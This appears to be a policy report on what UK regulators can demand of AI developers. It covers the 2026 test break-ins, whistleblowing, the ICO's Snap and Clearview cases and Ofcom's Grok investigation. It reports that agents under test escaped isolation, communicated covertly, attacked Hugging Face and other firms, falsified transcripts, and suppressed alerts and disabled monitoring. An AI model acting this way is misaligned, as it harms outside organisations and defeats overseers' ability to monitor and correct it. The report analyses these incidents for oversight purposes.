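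The FTC can act against deceptive practices, much as the CMA can. It can also act against unfair ones, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. That could cover a dangerous practice even if the company had never made any claim about it. But the test is still harm to consumers, so the FTC would have trouble using it to set a minimum testing period for models used only by a company's own engineers.

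The FTC also doesn't need to suspect a particular company before it asks questions. Claims Journal (2025) describes a separate power to demand information for market studies, which can take years to finish but can also feed into investigations. The CMA has a similar power for its own market studies, so the two countries differ partly because of what their regulators have chosen to do. The FTC also has an advantage because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their headquarters, and presumably most of the relevant records, in the United States. It has no obligation to share what it learns with the CMA or AISI.

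### How outsiders learn of unpublished rules

A regulator is unlikely to ask about a rule it has never heard of, and the people who know the rules best work for the companies. Several left in 2026 and spoke publicly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Koopman (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* that Coxon had been invited to give evidence to the UK Parliament. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called its culture "broken", according to the outlet Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

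The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) does not list Coxon as a witness for 13 October. The first panel listed Adler; Geoffrey Irving, formerly of AISI; the AI researcher Aengus Lynch; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo told MPs that he had felt pressure to soften his public statements and that the company had stopped the publication of some internal research and forecasts. Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, also reports Adler's account of resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous".

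This is useful evidence about how openly a company discusses risk, but less useful for finding out what its current rules are. Adler left in late 2024 and acknowledged that the culture might have changed since. Former employees can point a regulator towards the right documents but may not have seen the latest versions.

The MPs put the evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind the same afternoon. In a statement afterwards from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, its chair, Liam Byrne, described "disarray among the tech giants" over what rules were needed. A select committee can call for witnesses and papers, and companies dislike refusing it in public. It can do little in practice to compel people who stay abroad, and it cannot order a company to change a policy.

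Former employees may also have a lot to lose by speaking. In 2024 Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise OpenAI, putting nearly $2 million of equity at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say that the company backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little protection. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining about broad confidentiality agreements. Ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but most of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal.

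UK law is better on this point. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers from dismissal or other mistreatment when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing in the public interest, including crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to anyone's health or safety. An engineer in London who reported the three-day rule could argue that deploying a poorly tested model on company systems endangered people, even though it broke no law. The engineer would need to reasonably believe this. A confidentiality agreement could not prevent a report that the Act protects. But the Act generally covers people who work in Great Britain, so it would do little for most staff at a Californian laboratory.

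Protection also depends on whom the worker tells. Reporting to the employer is the simplest route. Outside the company, the law favours a "prescribed person", a body or individual officially listed to receive reports about a particular field. The ICO is listed for data protection and the CMA for consumer and competition law. MPs are listed too, but only for matters within another listed body's field.

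The list does not appear to have an entry for AI safety or for AISI. The nearest match for the three-day rule may be the health and safety authorities, whose fields include dangers that people's work poses to the public. They are unlikely to have anyone who can judge whether a model might escape from a test. The committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth*, lists insufficient protection for whistleblowers as the last of its ten gaps.

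The engineer could still take the rule to AISI, whose staff would understand it, but the report would have to meet stricter conditions, like those for telling a journalist. Unless the matter was exceptionally serious, the engineer would normally need to have raised it with the employer first or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. An employment tribunal would also consider whether going to AISI was reasonable in the circumstances. It might well decide that it was, but the engineer could not be sure of that beforehand.

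## The 2026 test break-ins: what the UK could have demanded

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. AISI reported a similar incident in its own testing. The incidents all happened during hacking exercises, which testers use to find out how much damage a model could do. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards for these exercises, so other organisations were protected mainly by the rules for isolating and monitoring the tests.

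### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed more at finding out how OpenAI scored the test than at stealing the answers.

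OpenAI had cut these tests off from the internet but let agents install software through a shared internal service, which the agents used to communicate and to get online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to misconduct. OpenAI ran it on many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

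Staff had warnings anyway. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting online without permission, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not know how significant this was. On 27 June an alert led staff to a test in which agents were communicating through the shared service. OpenAI admits in its technical report that the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity knocked the service out. OpenAI removed their access, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board by the following day.

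A regulator would want to see the rule that the on-call staff were applying on 27 June, if there was one, and to know who could have overruled them. METR did not investigate this. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 July or later. OpenAI set the period, and the scope excluded the company's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR reports that, apart from the redactions it flagged, none removed anything important to its conclusions. METR stands by its findings but says that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of its judgement calls. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but there is little evidence of what the staff did besides OpenAI's own account.

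OpenAI has since tightened its rules and now requires the monitoring software for all training by trial and error and all tests in which its stronger models use tools. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A regulator might well have ordered changes like these, but OpenAI chose them itself and can relax them.

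OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it understood what had happened. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI realised on 20 July that the agents were its own, told Hugging Face and went public the next day. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that its agents had also used exposed passwords to enter four accounts at four other services.

### Three developers and one contractor

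OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber security tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest dating from April. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the incidents.

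In one incident the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environments, and acknowledged that nobody had properly checked the connections before the tests or watched the logs while they ran.

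In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. It had since widened the search to 481 million. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, but it now thought the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic deserves some credit for correcting itself in public, and it has agreed to an investigation by METR in which its employees may share confidential information. But a regulator that had accepted the July explanation might have ordered only better network settings.

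Meta's incident became public on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reported that a testing partner's mistake had given the model internet access. The partner was again Irregular, and the model was Muse Spark, according to a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

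Google confirmed on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Sabin (2026) explains in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the exercise involved a fictional company with the same name as a real one. The model stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google said that it had contacted the affected companies and that its testing partner, again Irregular, had changed its procedures.

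Irregular said it told the relevant developers in late July. If Google was among them, it waited about seven weeks before publicly confirming the incidents. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says in its headline that Google kept them quiet "for months", which is fair only if the count starts in May. Anthropic published within a week of finding its first three incidents, so faster disclosure was possible.

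Someone familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. A public body reviewing a developer's containment policy would therefore have to read the developer's contracts with testing companies too. It would also need a way to get information from those companies, because a developer may not know how they have set up the machines.

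### AISI's own incident

AISI had a similar problem between 25 and 28 July, when agents in its tests took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. The actions came from 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including using fake accounts against a software developer, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but conceded that several cases had come close to it.

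AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so no isolation rule failed here. It had not told them what they must not do online. It had considered this an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert.

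Later that day AISI cut off all users' access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI published its findings on 4 August. It now requires a positive reason for giving a test internet access, and is introducing live monitoring that can block actions outside the scope of a test. It also planned an outside review by METR. AISI's containment policy was the only one in the series of break-ins that UK ministers could have ordered changed, because AISI is part of the government.

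### If Hugging Face had been British

Suppose Hugging Face were a company in Leeds, and the attack in July had otherwise gone exactly as it did.

The Leeds firm would first have to consider the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. A firm that suffers a personal data breach must tell the ICO without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk to individuals is high, the firm must tell them as well. According to a Hugging Face statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the attackers got into five customer datasets, so the firm would have to find out quickly whether these contained personal data.

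The firm would report without knowing whose agents had attacked it, as Hugging Face did on 16 July. It could describe the damage, but not OpenAI's rules on isolating tests or the alert of 27 June. The 72-hour deadline starts only when the victim becomes aware of the breach. If a British firm had been among the organisations that noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, the ICO might have waited months for a report, even though the evidence was already in the developer's logs.

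OpenAI would have its own duty to report only if it was a controller of the data, the organisation that decides why and how to use it. The ICO could argue that OpenAI became a controller when its agents copied people's details. OpenAI would reply that it never decided to collect them. It could also argue that the UK GDPR did not cover a test carried out in California, because the law generally applies to a foreign company's use of data only when that use is connected with the company's UK operations, or with selling to or monitoring people in the UK.

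The ICO can issue enforcement notices, and could certainly use one to order the Leeds firm to improve its security. A notice to OpenAI would have to overcome both objections. Even then, it would most naturally concern the copied data, for instance by requiring OpenAI to delete it. A general order on how to isolate agents under test would be much harder to justify, particularly for tests that involve no personal information.

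The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 might also apply. They cover essential services, including energy, transport, health and water, as well as larger online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing providers. A platform that stores and runs other people's AI models could well count as a cloud provider. If so, it would have to notify the ICO, which also supervises digital services under these rules, within 72 hours of learning of an incident with a substantial impact on its service. A water company or hospital would report to the authority for its own sector.

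The July attack might not meet this test. The agents took passwords and private code, but if the platform kept running normally, the firm might reasonably decide that the impact on its service was not substantial. If it did report the attack, the ICO could inspect the firm, order it to fix its defences and fine it up to £17 million for the most serious failings. Training models would not in itself bring OpenAI under these powers.

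The NIS rules would not clearly cover the policy that failed, even if OpenAI counted as a cloud provider because it sells access to its models over the internet. A provider's duties under the rules concern the systems it relies on to deliver its service. The agents escaped from a research environment, and OpenAI says that customers' data and the availability of its products were unaffected.

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 is aimed at hackers and does not require anyone to report an attack, so the Leeds firm could choose whether and when to go to the police. The main obstacle to a prosecution would be finding somebody who had committed an offence. OpenAI's location would matter less, because the Act covers attacks from abroad on computers in the UK.

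A person commits the basic offence if they cause a computer to do something in order to gain access that they know is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a person in law, and OpenAI's staff do not appear to have known that their agents were inside Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The Act has more serious offences for people who are reckless about causing damage, but they must also know that their actions are unauthorised. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June knew that agents were misbehaving on OpenAI's own network, which is different from knowing about an attack on someone else. A developer that left the same gap open today would look far more careless, but carelessness alone would still not make it guilty of these offences.

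A conviction would normally bring a fine or a prison sentence without changing the company's testing rules. The one possible exception is a serious crime prevention order under the Serious Crime Act 2007, which can restrict how a company runs its business. In principle, an order could require a developer to keep its tests on separate networks. But a court would first have to find that the company had been involved in a serious crime, and prosecutors would again have to show who knew what.

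### What UK authorities did, and what American law required

In public, the UK government responded mainly with warnings, a proposal for new law and AISI's investigation of itself. *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reported on 13 October that Narayan wanted more done about unauthorised activity by AI agents. A clause on AI agents was added to the government's cyber security bill the same month. No UK regulator appears to have demanded documents from any of the four developers over the break-ins.

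Regulators had foreseen part of the problem. In March, a forum of four UK regulators published a paper warning that AI agents in competitive markets might develop hidden strategies and collude on a large scale, according to *The UK needs better AI governance*, an August opinion article in GlobalCapital. The agents in OpenAI's tests secretly pooled their work, though they were not trading in a market. The forum is voluntary, and publishing the warning gave its members no new power over a laboratory.

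In the US, California, New York and Illinois have laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents, but these might not have covered the Hugging Face attack either. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine these laws in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation. Most of the reportable categories require physical injury or enormous financial damage. The only category that could plausibly apply covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

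Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack met every part of this definition. They wrote in July, before METR reported that the agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts and had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. That finding makes deception easier to prove, but it does less to settle the question of catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest part. If a report was due, it would have needed little more than the date and a short summary, and a state could not have learned from these why the test continued after 27 June.

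They suggest requiring developers to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, even if nobody has been hurt, and letting authorities investigate further. This is sensible, since a developer often can't tell how serious an incident is until someone investigates it. The hypothetical Leeds firm would benefit too, because the duty to report would fall on the company that has the logs.

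### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, got evidence from OpenAI without needing a reporting law. He announced an investigation of the company in September, served it with a subpoena on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

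The complaint also accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its safety practices. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The evidence from late May and June gives that claim some support, although the warnings are easier to interpret now than they were then. Bonta also cites OpenAI's admission in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

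OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major developer had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Anthropic, Google and Meta did have incidents of their own, but that is a weaker answer to the claims about ignored warnings and misleading statements, which concern OpenAI's own conduct.

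Bonta is relying on two broad legal grounds, neither written for AI. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. The penalties would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size unless the court counted a great many violations, so the orders matter more. A court could use them to set requirements for how OpenAI contains its tests, but only if the state wins, which could take years.

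In England too, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction to stop a public nuisance. In 1957, the Court of Appeal upheld one against a Welsh quarry whose dust and vibrations disturbed its neighbours. Nobody appears to have tried this against an AI developer. The Attorney General would have to show that badly contained tests endangered the public at large and not just one company in Leeds, and would have no power like California's to subpoena evidence before suing. An English court could probably hear the claim if the damage occurred in England. Enforcing an injunction against a laboratory in San Francisco would be harder. Bonta avoids this difficulty because he is suing OpenAI in the city where it has its headquarters.

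## Snap, Clearview and Grok: what the data protection and online safety regulators can require

The ICO, which regulates data protection, and Ofcom, which regulates online safety, can both make AI companies hand over internal documents and order some changes. In 2023 the ICO made Snap produce its risk assessments for a chatbot, and Snap rewrote them under threat of an order. Since January 2026 Ofcom has been using its powers to investigate sexualised images that people made with xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. However, the ICO's power over internal AI policies covers only the handling of personal information, and Ofcom's covers only certain online services and kinds of harmful content.

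### The ICO's notices

The UK GDPR already requires a document similar to an internal AI policy, called a data protection impact assessment. An organisation must write one before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must describe what the organisation will do with the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures to reduce them. If a high risk would remain even with those measures, the organisation must consult the ICO before it starts. The organisation doesn't have to publish the assessment.

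The Data Protection Act 2018 lets the ICO use an information notice to demand these assessments and much other information. The ICO can also issue an assessment notice, which allows its staff to enter premises, inspect equipment, watch how a company handles data and interview employees. An enforcement notice can even ban a use of personal data altogether. Companies can appeal to a tribunal against any of these notices.

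The maximum fine for breaching the law's basic principles or ignoring a notice is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a poor impact assessment is lower, at £8.7 million or 2%. A company that ignored a notice to hand over a poor assessment could therefore, in theory, be fined more for withholding it than for its poor quality.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 strengthened the ICO's powers to investigate. The ICO can now demand specific documents as well as information. It can require a company to pay for a report by an ICO-approved expert, much as financial regulators do with skilled person reports. If it suspects a breach, it can also summon current and former staff to answer questions. Questioning former staff could be particularly useful with AI developers, since some of the people who know most about their unwritten practices have left.

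### How the ICO got Snap to rewrite its risk assessment

Snap, the Californian company that runs the messaging app Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all UK users on 19 April. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), more than a third of My AI's daily users in the first weeks were aged 13 to 17.

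The ICO began by informally requesting the impact assessment. Snap declined, saying that it was a "live document" and that it would rather answer some general questions first. On 19 May the ICO issued an information notice for every version. Snap sent the latest one a week later, followed by three earlier ones with parts blacked out. It said that revealing links to its internal systems could put its security at risk. The ICO insisted, and by 5 June it had all four in full. On 23 June it issued a second notice requiring the documents behind the assessments. In its reply, Snap also listed the executives and teams that had considered and approved the launch.

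The ICO obtained the complete text 17 days after formally demanding it from a company that had just refused to share it. It also obtained old versions, supporting documents and the names of the people who decided, all of which a reviewer would want to see when examining a rule like the three-day one.

Snap's assessments rated each risk in a table, often in a single word, without explaining how Snap had arrived at the rating. They relied on company policies to keep conversations from being tracked, but did not explain what those policies were. The early versions also relied on an on-screen warning against sharing sensitive information, but Snap then moved the warning to a support page without giving a reason.

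On 6 October the ICO sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice. The ICO proposed to ban Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until Snap had written an adequate assessment and the ICO had approved it in writing. The ban would in effect have closed the chatbot in the UK.

Snap delivered a fifth version on 22 November. It traced what happened to users' data step by step, including what Snap passed to OpenAI and to Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements. It described seven main risks, among them harmful answers and teenagers relying on the chatbot for emotional support, and rated the likelihood and severity of each. It also explained which other safeguards Snap had considered and rejected. In December Snap also revised the notice users see when they first open My AI, restoring the warning about sensitive information, and by February 2024 parents could switch the chatbot off on a teenager's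 account.

The ICO decided in May 2024 that the fifth version complied with the law, so it had no grounds for an enforcement notice. It made no order and imposed no fine. My AI had been running for almost nine months by the time Snap produced that version.

The Snap case is good evidence that a UK regulator can obtain an unpublished AI document and get a foreign company to change it, but weaker evidence that the regulator can judge whether a risk is acceptable. Snap had concluded, for example, that people would if anything be more cautious with My AI than with ordinary search services. The ICO made no finding on whether this was true, and said that accepting the assessment did not mean endorsing Snap's conclusions. It relied on a High Court ruling about police facial recognition, which requires an organisation to use reasonable judgement after reasonable enquiry. Under that ruling, an assessment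 fails if it starts from something demonstrably false or is clearly inadequate. A regulator applying this test to the three-day rule would ask whether the developer had considered the length of the period carefully, and the developer could pass by arguing well for a period that was still too short.

The duty to consult the ICO in advance has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the company's own rating of the risk, as many of the requirements in safety frameworks do. A company that rates the remaining risk as medium need not consult anyone. All four early versions rated the remaining risk to teenagers as high and recorded that Snap accepted it, which should have meant consulting the ICO before launch. Snap said that it had meant to write "medium" and had copied the mistake from one version to the next. The ICO noted some inconsistencies in this account, which may well be true,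 but accepted it after a senior executive gave a signed witness statement.

The ICO sent the notices to Snap, not OpenAI, because Snap decided how My AI used people's data and OpenAI processed the data on Snap's behalf. The ICO therefore learned a lot about the safeguards around the chatbot but much less about how OpenAI had tested the underlying model.

Developers have also changed their practices without formal orders. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that ten leading developers of general-purpose models operating in the UK had changed their data protection practices, or promised to, after the ICO intervened. The ICO's *Millions of UK AI users* (2026) credits its work with changes to generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, including better security and pauses in the use of data until the companies could meet their legal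 obligations. This is the ICO's account of its own success, but ten developers is a large share of the industry. The companies probably cooperated partly because they knew the ICO could issue an information notice if they refused.

### Clearview and the reach of UK law

Snap accepted that UK law applied to it. Its London office and its UK users were each enough to bring My AI under the UK GDPR.

Clearview AI is a harder case. The American company collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces the ability to search them. In May 2022 the ICO fined it more than £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice that ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. Because Clearview was not selling to UK customers, the ICO had to show that the company's work was connected with monitoring people's behaviour.

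The dispute has lasted more than four years. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears initial appeals, ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction. On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal allowed the ICO's appeal in part, finding that Clearview's processing was related to the monitoring its clients carry out. Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The appeal is about how far data protection law extends abroad (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*). The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December, so the Upper Tribunal's ruling is the latest.

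Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour and says an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). It also argues that UK law does not cover services for foreign governments. Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO in court, replies that only governments themselves can claim that kind of protection. If Clearview wins on services for foreign governments, a foreign AI developer might make the same argument about its work for its own country's police or security services.

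Most frontier developers are in a position more like Snap's than Clearview's. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind all have London offices and UK users, so they would find it hard to argue that UK law does not cover those users' data. The Clearview ruling will matter more for a developer that has trained a model on British people's photographs or posts but has no UK office or customers.

Winning on jurisdiction would not guarantee payment either. American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign regulators, so if a company has no assets in the UK, the ICO may have nothing to seize. A company with a UK business to protect is more likely to pay. Reddit, also an American company, withdrew its appeal against a £14.47 million fine for failing to protect children's data and must now pay in full (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*).

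### Ofcom's powers over online services

The Online Safety Act 2023 goes further than data protection law because it gives companies duties about what their systems do to people, as well as what they do with data. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* lists three types of service that the Act covers: those where users share content with each other, such as social networks; those that search more than one website or database; and those that publish pornography. The first two must assess the risk that users will come across illegal content, keep a written record of the assessment and take proportionate steps to reduce the risk. Those that children are likely to use must also assess and reduce the risks to children.

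Companies must do a new assessment before they make any significant change to a service's design or operation. A social network that wants to add an image generator therefore has a legal duty to consider safety before release. UK law does not impose this duty on AI developers in general.

Ofcom can send a company an information notice requiring anything it reasonably needs to do its job. It can also require the company to run tests or let Ofcom staff remotely watch its algorithms work. Ignoring a notice can lead to a fine or prosecution, and the company may have to name a senior manager who can be held criminally responsible for its answer. In September 2026, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £30,000 for failing to respond to a notice, on top of £700,000 for having no age checks (Ofcom, 2026). A £30,000 fine would be too small to matter to a frontier developer, but the legal maximum is far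 higher.

Ofcom can order a skilled person report to investigate a suspected breach or to understand the risk of one. It can also interview staff and audit the company. Ofcom publishes codes of practice that recommend specific measures, and the law treats a company that follows them as having met the related duties. A company can choose other measures, but must then be able to show that they work.

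Before Ofcom can order a change, it must issue a provisional notice that sets out the suspected breach and the evidence, and give the company a chance to respond. If Ofcom still thinks the company has broken the law, it issues a final decision, in which it can order the company to take specified steps by a deadline. Ofcom can also fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

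If a company ignores all this, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to stop dealing with the service, or internet providers to block it in the UK. These orders bind other businesses, many of them in the UK, so they can work against a company with no British staff or property. Ofcom (2026) says that the bar for blocking is high and that it is unlikely to seek blocking orders routinely, because of the effect on freedom of expression.

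### Grok on X

In late 2025 people began using Grok's account on X to "undress" photographs of real people, including children, and the images spread widely. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* says that Ofcom was not satisfied with X's first explanation. By 15 January X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but carried on investigating.

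Ofcom first examined whether X had properly assessed the risk of such images, which meant looking at the company's internal documents. It sent X legally binding demands for information within a week of opening the case, and sent more later. It also ran its own tests. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation around the world, records that Ofcom planned a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok for February and March, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. This resembles AISI's testing of models, except that Ofcom did not need the company's agreement and can use what it finds to enforce the law.

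The investigation has since produced one confirmed change. Ofcom found that in certain circumstances X was showing pornography to accounts that had not passed an age check, and X fixed the problem immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) acknowledges that this problem had little to do with the Grok images that prompted the investigation. On 14 October 2026 Ofcom put aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content.

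That part was still open in early December, eleven months after the investigation began. Ofcom had not announced a provisional finding, a fine or an order, though it had promised an update by the end of the year. The delay is partly justified, because X could appeal against a rushed decision and might win. But an AI company can release several new versions of a model in eleven months, so Ofcom could end up ruling on a system that few people still use.

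X's change in January suggests that a public investigation can work quickly, even before the regulator orders anything. It is unclear how much Ofcom contributed, because regulators elsewhere and the public were also putting pressure on X. But in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had still found explicit AI-generated content on Grok's platform.

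### The chatbot that Ofcom could not investigate

Ofcom could investigate illegal images that Grok made on X, but it announced on 3 February that it could not investigate xAI's standalone Grok service for creating them. The Online Safety Act's illegal content duties apply to content that users share with one another or find through a search. They don't apply when a chatbot makes an image at a user's request without searching the internet or giving other users access to the image.

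Ofcom did have some power over xAI. It continued to demand answers from the company and considered investigating whether the standalone service had the age checks that the Act requires for pornography. But age checks would only keep children from seeing explicit images, which does not help the people depicted in them.

The ICO opened an investigation into both X and xAI the same day, to establish whether they had used people's data lawfully in developing and running Grok, and whether they had built in suitable safeguards against harmful images. This investigation could reach further into the company than Ofcom's, because the law on personal data applies to a photograph of a real person whether or not anyone shares the result. It does not appear to have concluded yet. Two regulators are examining different aspects of one chatbot, an example of the fragmentation that the Joint Committee on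 Human Rights criticised.

Ministers could use their power under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to close this gap in the Online Safety Act. The law firm Wiggin quotes the text, which allows regulations to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from "illegal AI-generated content" and from the use of AI services to commit or help with priority offences. Priority offences are the crimes the Online Safety Act singles out, such as terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud. Both Wiggin and Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* also describe a new offence of making or supplying a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content.

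On 8 December 2026 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) began a consultation on how to use the new power. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says the consultation covers chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. Companies would have to assess the risk that their services produce illegal content and take steps to reduce that risk, and Ofcom could investigate and fine those that did not. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later that year. A year or more after the Grok images appeared, standalone chatbots that neither search the internet nor let users share content are still outside the illegal content duties, and will remain so until the regulations take effect.

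### Could either regulator reach the three-day rule?

The ICO might be able to act under the UK GDPR, which requires companies to protect personal data with security measures that suit the risk, and to test those measures regularly. If the engineers in the example let their new model run experiments on a system that also stores British customers' conversations, the ICO could argue that the three-day rule is part of how the company protects those conversations, since a misbehaving model might copy or leak them. It could then demand the rule and the test logs, commission an expert report and summon the engineers. Its power to obtain the policy would be strong, provided it could show the connection with personal data.

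The ICO's power to assess the rule would be narrower. It would consider whether three days of testing was enough to keep customers' conversations safe, not whether it was enough to keep the model from attacking another company. The same limit would apply to any order. An enforcement notice could prohibit the developer from giving the model access to the conversations until it had tested the model properly. But the developer could comply by moving the conversations to a separate system, and continue using the model from the fourth day.

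In theory the ICO has a much stronger power, because most large models learn from text that includes personal information. If a developer had trained a model unlawfully, the ICO could order it to stop using the data, which might force the developer to withdraw or retrain the model. The ICO would have to justify such a drastic order as a response to a breach of data protection law. It could not properly threaten one to obtain longer testing for other reasons.

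Ofcom would have more trouble regulating internal use. The Online Safety Act exempts services that a business provides only as internal tools for its own staff, and a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use is not yet a service to the UK public. Ofcom would have a better case if the developer planned to add the model to a social network or search service. The company would then have to assess the risks of illegal content before adding it, and Ofcom could ask how long the company had tested the model and what it had looked for. If those tests were inadequate, Ofcom could order the company to test for child abuse images before release. But it could not require a test of whether the model can break out of its environment, because that is unrelated to what users see.

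Policies on dangerous capabilities fall mostly outside both regimes. A recipe for a pathogen contains no personal data, so the ICO would have no reason to ask for a developer's policy on biological weapons. Ofcom might have a reason in some cases, since terrorism is among the priority offences and a chatbot that searches the internet already falls partly within the Act. Ofcom could ask the chatbot's provider how it stops search results from helping terrorists. It would have a weaker basis for asking what the model can do without searching, which is what developers' own tests of biological knowledge mostly measure.

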